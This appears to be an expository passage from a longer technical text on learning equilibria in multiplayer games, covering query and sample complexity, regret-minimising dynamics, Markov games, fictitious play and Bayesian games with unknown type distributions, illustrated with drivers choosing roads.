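With ten leader actions instead of three, the 20 followers can have up to 374 million regions instead of 821. Over 10,000 rounds, the regret bound, including constants, rises only from about 830 to 1,350, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of regions. But the leader might have to solve 374 million linear programs in every round.

Some heavy computation of this kind is probably unavoidable. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2006 that finding the leader's best strategy is NP-hard when the number of leader actions can grow, even if the distribution of types is known. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that even approximating the leader's best utility to within a certain constant factor is NP-hard. A method whose regret is polynomial in n, k and L would therefore need more than polynomial time in L, unless P = NP.

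## Players learning a game with many participants

The leader in a Stackelberg game knows what every follower wants and only has to learn how common each type of follower is. When n players move at the same time, they may also have to learn the payoffs. If 20 drivers each choose between two roads every morning, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible joint actions. The drivers' behaviour is a distribution over these joint actions, and their payoffs form a table with one entry per driver for each joint action, or about 21 million numbers.

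The distribution of play can be simple while the payoff table is complicated, or the reverse. If each driver always takes the same road, observing one morning is enough to learn the distribution of play, but not the travel times under other choices. If travel times depend only on how many cars take each road, 40 numbers determine the whole payoff table, even if the drivers' choices depend on each other in complicated ways. The k^n/ε² bound for arbitrary distributions therefore doesn't imply that players need exponentially many payoffs, and a lower bound on the number of payoffs needed implies nothing about how hard it is to learn the distribution of play.

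### Three kinds of equilibrium

In a *Nash equilibrium*, the players choose their actions independently, each from their own mixed strategy, so the joint action follows a product distribution. Nobody can gain on average by changing strategy. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator draws a joint action from a joint distribution, which need not be a product, and tells each player only their own action. Nobody can gain on average by replacing some recommended actions with others. In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, nobody can gain on average by committing to one fixed action before hearing the recommendation. An ε-approximate equilibrium allows average gains of up to ε. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

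Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing. A driver who goes gets 1 if the other stops and 0 if both go, while a driver who stops always gets 0.5. If each goes with probability 1/2, independently of the other, they are in a Nash equilibrium and average 0.5 each. If they follow a traffic light that picks one of them at random to go, they are in a correlated equilibrium and average 0.75 each.

The game can be extended with a third action, stopping with the engine running, which always pays 0.4. If the light tells one driver to go and the other to stop with the engine running, each earns 0.7 on average, more than any fixed action would pay. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium, because a driver told to stop with the engine running gains 0.1 by switching it off. With only two actions per player, the two concepts coincide, because committing to one action changes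 what a player does only when the mediator recommends the other.

### Payoff queries and Nash equilibrium

In the *query model*, an algorithm queries one joint action at a time and receives every player's payoff for it. With n players and k actions each, it can read the whole payoff table in k^n queries. Babichenko (2013), in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium can require exponentially many queries in n, even for randomized algorithms and with only two actions per player.

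This result concerns *well-supported* equilibria, in which players use only actions within ε of the best. An ordinary ε-equilibrium also allows a player to choose a very bad action occasionally. Xi Chen, Yu Cheng and Bo Tang extended the result to ordinary equilibria with a bound exponential in n/log n. Rubinstein's *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) then proved a bound exponential in n, which holds even if a small fraction of the players may act against their own interests.

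Babichenko's proof encodes a path in the payoffs of a game. The path runs along the edges of an n-dimensional cube and defines a function f from the cube to itself, whose only approximate fixed points are near the path's end. One group of n players chooses a point x in the cube, with one player per coordinate, and another group chooses a point y. Players in the first group earn more the closer x is to y, and those in the second earn more the closer y is to f(x). In equilibrium x is therefore close to f(x), which makes it an approximate fixed point and puts it near the path's end. A query reveals only what the path does near one point, and the path can pass through exponentially many corners, so neither following it nor guessing finds the end quickly.

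The constants are very small. With two actions per player, the bound is 2^(n/22,170), for ε below one in ten million, so it exceeds a million queries only when there are more than 440,000 players. With 3,609 actions per player, the bound is about 2 million queries for 300 players. These theorems show that the number of queries grows exponentially in the worst case, but they don't rule out a fast method for 20 drivers.

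The hard part is finding an equilibrium. To check a proposed one, an algorithm can draw joint actions from the players' mixed strategies and query each one, along with the 20 joint actions in which one driver switches. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, about 31,000 queries, or 3 percent of the number of joint actions, are enough to estimate every driver's possible gain to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Foster, Foster and colleagues, 2023) proves that learning an equilibrium is statistically equivalent to a problem with one decision-maker who never observes the rewards. In a game, the players see what they earned, but not how much each could have gained by deviating.

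*Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that players may have to exchange exponentially many bits to reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, even if they all know their own payoffs and only have to learn about each other's. If they communicate only through their choices between two actions, each player conveys at most one bit per round, so any such learning process can take exponentially many rounds.

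Some games need fewer queries. Babichenko cites a result by Paul Goldberg and Aaron Roth that the number of queries is polynomial in n, k and the length of the game's description. The two-road game has a short description, so the exponential bound does not apply to it. Games in which no player can change anyone else's payoff by more than 1/n are also easier. For these games, *Logarithmic Query Complexity for Approximate Nash Computation in Large Games* (2016) gives a way to find a rough approximation of a Nash equilibrium with a number of queries that grows like log n.

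### Low regret for every player

A player's regret, like the leader's, is the total shortfall from the best fixed choice, which here is a single action. Suppose every player's regret after T rounds is at most εT, and a mediator draws one of the T past rounds at random and recommends the actions played in it. The most a player can gain by committing to a fixed action is the player's regret divided by T, which is at most ε. The record of play is therefore an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

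Each player can keep their regret low without knowing anything about the others. One standard method, Hedge, chooses action b with probability proportional to exp(ηU_b), where U_b is the total payoff that b would have earned so far and η controls how quickly the player responds. Let W be the sum of exp(ηU_b) over the player's k actions. By the lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality, ln W rises in each round by at most η times the player's expected payoff plus η²/8. It starts at ln k, and after T rounds it is at least η times the total payoff of the best action. The regret is therefore at most

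(ln k)/η + ηT/8,

which equals √(T·ln k/2) for the best choice of η. The calculation allows the other players to do anything at all, so neither their number nor the size of the payoff table appears in the bound.

This bound is for expected payoffs, and the actions a player draws can earn less than expected. If all 20 drivers use the method, about 540 rounds bring every driver's average regret below 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. With T = 540, η is about 0.1, so a driver is 2.7 times as likely to choose a road that would have earned 10 more in total than the other.

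An algorithm that simulates these 20 drivers needs 21 queries per round, one for the joint action played and one for each driver's alternative. In total it needs about 11,300 queries, or about 1 percent of the number of joint actions. With 30 drivers, it needs about 17,500 queries, and there are more than a billion joint actions.

The resulting distribution gives positive probability to at most 540 joint actions. Whether a driver can gain by choosing differently depends only on those and on the joint actions that differ from them by one driver's choice, so the rest of the table doesn't matter. By contrast, in a Nash equilibrium where all 20 drivers mix, every joint action has positive probability. The algorithm must be randomized, however, because deterministic algorithms need exponentially many queries even for an approximate correlated equilibrium, according to a proof by Sergiu Hart and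 Noam Nisan that Babichenko cites.

Players who see only the payoff of the action they took have to experiment, which raises their regret to about √(kT), up to logarithmic factors. According to *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023), this bound also does not depend on the number of players.

### Games with several steps

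In a *Markov game*, the players' actions also determine the next state of their environment, and an episode consists of several steps. If the drivers choose a road at every junction, for example, the state includes where they all are. Song, Mei and Bai (2022), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, show that an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium of a game with H steps and S states takes on the order of

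H⁵·S·k/ε²

episodes to learn, up to logarithmic factors. With 20 players, two actions, five steps, ten states and ε = 0.1, this is about 6 million. An earlier method that estimates the consequences of every joint action has a bound of H⁴·S²·k^n/ε², or 6.6 trillion.

Song and colleagues avoid the exponential factor by having each player estimate only the value of each state. Every player runs a separate low-regret method for each state and step, treating the others as part of the environment. After learning, the players combine their records into a joint policy, and they need a shared source of random numbers to carry it out.

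In a one-step game, the players' independent play is itself the approximate equilibrium. Foster, Golowich and Kakade prove that this need not hold in Markov games. They consider sequences of T *product policies*, in which the players randomize independently. For some games whose numbers of states, steps and actions per player are polynomial in n, finding a sequence with average regret below order 1/n takes exponentially many queries, unless T is also exponential in n. This holds even if one central algorithm controls all the players.

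The hard games repeat a one-step game many times within an episode. Suppose a mediator draws one of the T product policies at random at the start. A deviating player can watch the first few steps, infer which policy the others are probably following, and play the best response to it. A standard prediction method keeps the player's total Kullback–Leibler error over the episode to at most ln T, which is about 14 for a million policies, so the predictions are accurate in most steps if the episode is long enough. The mixture can therefore be an equilibrium only if the policies are close to Nash equilibria of the one-step game in many steps, and finding those takes exponentially many queries.

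The other players could try to deter such a deviation by punishing it later in the episode. Foster and colleagues therefore add an adviser, who names a player and an action in each step and earns whatever that player would have gained by switching to that action. The named player loses the same amount. The adviser can always earn at least 0 on average, so the threat of punishment has no effect.

This does not contradict the result of Song and colleagues. Their type of method produces a joint policy that mixes exponentially many product policies, too many to identify within an episode. One can still store the mixture compactly, as a record of the learning phase and instructions for sampling from it. Foster and colleagues also cite a positive result for players who compare themselves only with policies that depend only on the current state. Such policies cannot use the early steps to identify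 what the other players are doing.

Nash equilibria are easier to learn in *Markov potential games*, where a single function changes by exactly as much as the payoff of any player who changes policy alone. Song and colleagues let one player at a time improve their policy. Each substantial improvement raises this function, which is bounded, so the process must end. The number of episodes needed grows with the sum of the players' action counts instead of the product.

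### Equilibria from a few samples of joint play

An observer who knows the payoffs may want to learn an equilibrium by watching people play it. Suppose the 20 players form ten pairs, and each pair plays matching pennies, in which one player earns 1 if their two coins match and the other earns 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability, so all 1,048,576 joint actions are equally likely.

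After 1,340 rounds, the total variation distance between the empirical joint distribution and the true one is more than 0.998. But with 95 percent probability, the empirical distribution is a 0.1-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. Whether it is one depends on only 40 averages, one for each player and fixed action. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound limit the errors in all of these averages at once.

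Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013), in *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application*, study this question for all three kinds of equilibrium. For Nash equilibria they use the product empirical distribution, because the players choose independently. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 20 players, their bounds for Nash and correlated equilibria, and the same calculation for coarse ones, give these numbers of samples:

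| Equilibrium | Order of growth | 2 actions | 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | log k + log n | 8,900 | 12,000 |
| Correlated | k·log k + log n | 1,500 | 93,000 |
| Coarse correlated | log k + log n | 1,300 | 2,100 |

The Nash figures are high because of the constants in the proof. Shuffling each player's column of past actions, as in the analysis of first-price auctions, reduces the figures to about 1,500 and 2,300.

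Correlated equilibria require more samples when there are many actions, because an action that occurs only once in the sample reveals everyone else's actions, as a bidder's valuation did in the first-price auctions. Babichenko and colleagues prove that even testing for an approximate correlated equilibrium can take at least √(k/2) samples. In their example, two players play matching pennies and each also announces a number that does not affect the payoffs. Their numbers always match. In one case their coins are fair and independent of the number, and in the other the number determines both coins, so a player who knows the number can win every time. Until some number occurs twice, the samples cannot distinguish the two cases, as with the paired distributions in uniformity testing.

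Sampling can also be used to prove that simple equilibria exist. If m samples form an approximate equilibrium with positive probability, at least one set of m samples forms such an equilibrium. By the shuffling argument, every game with 20 players and two actions has a 0.1-approximate Nash equilibrium in which all probabilities are multiples of 1/877. *Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria* (2013) shows that there are also approximate correlated equilibria that are uniform over a list of joint actions whose length is polynomial in log k and log n.

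An equilibrium can be hard to find even when it has a short description. There are about 10^59 ways to choose 20 multiples of 1/877 between 0 and 1, and the exponential lower bound on queries still holds.

### Tracking the payoffs of one's own actions

In *fictitious play*, a learning process from around 1950, each player assumes that the others choose independently with their past frequencies, and plays the best response to those frequencies. If 20 drivers each choose between two roads, each driver must average over the 524,288 joint actions of the other 19 to evaluate a road.

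Marden, Arslan and Shamma (2009), in *Joint strategy fictitious play with inertia for potential games*, use the joint frequencies of the others' actions instead. This appears to require far more memory, but a player never has to store those frequencies. The expected payoff of action b under the joint empirical distribution is just the average payoff that b would have earned in the past rounds. If V_b is this average after t rounds and u_b is what b would have earned in the next round, the player updates

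V_b ← V_b + (u_b − V_b)/(t + 1).

Each driver therefore keeps two averages, one per road. If the other drivers' choices come from a fixed distribution, both averages are probably accurate to within 0.05 after 1,000 mornings, although the joint frequencies may still be far off. To update both averages, a driver needs to know how long the other road would have taken, for example from traffic reports.

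*A Computationally Efficient Implementation of Fictitious Play for Large-Scale Games* (2015) treats this method of using joint frequencies as fundamentally different from fictitious play, since the two can value the same action differently. Suppose two other players alternate between left and right, always matching each other. A bet pays 1 if they choose differently, and a safe action pays 0.3. A player using fictitious play multiplies the others' separate frequencies, values the bet at about 0.5 and keeps losing it. A player using the joint frequencies values the bet at 0 and takes the safe action.

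When players best-respond to past averages, they can all switch at once. If all 20 drivers start on the same road, they all see that the other road would have been faster and switch to it. To prevent this, Marden and colleagues add *inertia*, meaning that a player who would prefer another action sometimes repeats the old one. They prove that in potential games, and a somewhat broader class, play then converges to a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. *Learning in Large-Scale Games and Cooperative Control* (Marden, 2007) applies the method to drivers choosing routes through a road network.

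Convergence can be slow even if every player has a perfect record of the past. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (2023) constructs two-player games with identical payoffs in which fictitious play needs exponentially many rounds in k to converge. Play spirals through the payoff table towards the best entry. Before each switch, the new action has to make up the lead that the old one accumulated over all earlier rounds, so the waits keep growing. With only one opponent, joint and separate frequencies are the same, so the bound also applies to Marden and colleagues' method when it is run without inertia. The delay comes from how the players respond to their data rather than from the number of players or samples.

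### Unknown distributions of types

In a *Bayesian game*, each player has a private type, such as a firm's production cost, and chooses an action after seeing it. The standard theory assumes that every player knows the joint distribution of types. With 20 players and two types each, the family with hidden signs alone contains 2^524,288 distributions, so most of them take at least about 524,000 bits to write down in any encoding. With 100 players, they would take about 2^99 bits. A player who is unsure which distribution is true would need a prior over all of these distributions. A symmetric Dirichlet prior takes only one number to specify, but a player who uses it learns as slowly here as in the survey.

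Tao and Xu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, assume instead that the distribution belongs to a known family with a limited number of parameters. For example, a family based on the normal distribution would need 20 means and 210 variances and covariances to describe the costs of 20 firms. The players may start with different priors over the parameters. In each round they play an equilibrium given their current beliefs, then everybody sees all the types and updates by Bayes' rule. The players consider only the current round, so nobody acts to influence what others learn.

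Players may be averse to two kinds of risk. One comes from their rivals' types, which remain unpredictable even when everyone knows the distribution. The other comes from not knowing the distribution's parameters, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Tao and Xu give one model that evaluates these risks separately and another that first averages over the parameters to get a single predictive distribution.

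The two models can differ even for risk-neutral players. Suppose that firms' costs are independent given the parameter, and that each cost is high with probability 0.2 or 0.8, depending on the parameter. A firm considers the two values equally likely. If it finds that its own cost is high, the chance that a rival's cost is also high is still 50 percent under the first model, but 68 percent under the second, where the firm's own cost is evidence about the parameter.

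As the players observe more rounds, their strategies in both models approach the equilibrium for the true distribution. If the average squared error of their beliefs about the parameters after t rounds shrinks like 1/t, and the type distribution changes smoothly with the parameters, the error in the strategies is of order 1/√t. The theorem also requires each player's own action to affect their marginal losses more than all rivals' actions combined do. This keeps small errors in beliefs from growing as players respond to each other.

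The rate holds only if the assumed family contains the true distribution. If the players wrongly assume independent types, for example, no amount of data will correct their beliefs. Testing that assumption can take exponentially many samples, as with the survey.

In some games, a player needs to learn much less than the joint distribution. Suppose each firm's sales fall in proportion to its own price and rise in proportion to the average price of its rivals. For each cost it might have, a risk-neutral firm then needs only one number, the rivals' expected average price given that cost. If the rivals' pricing strategies are stable, the firm can estimate these numbers by averaging past prices, without assuming anything about how the firms' costs are related. A risk-averse firm needs the distribution of that average price, which is still the distribution of a single quantity however many rivals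 there are.
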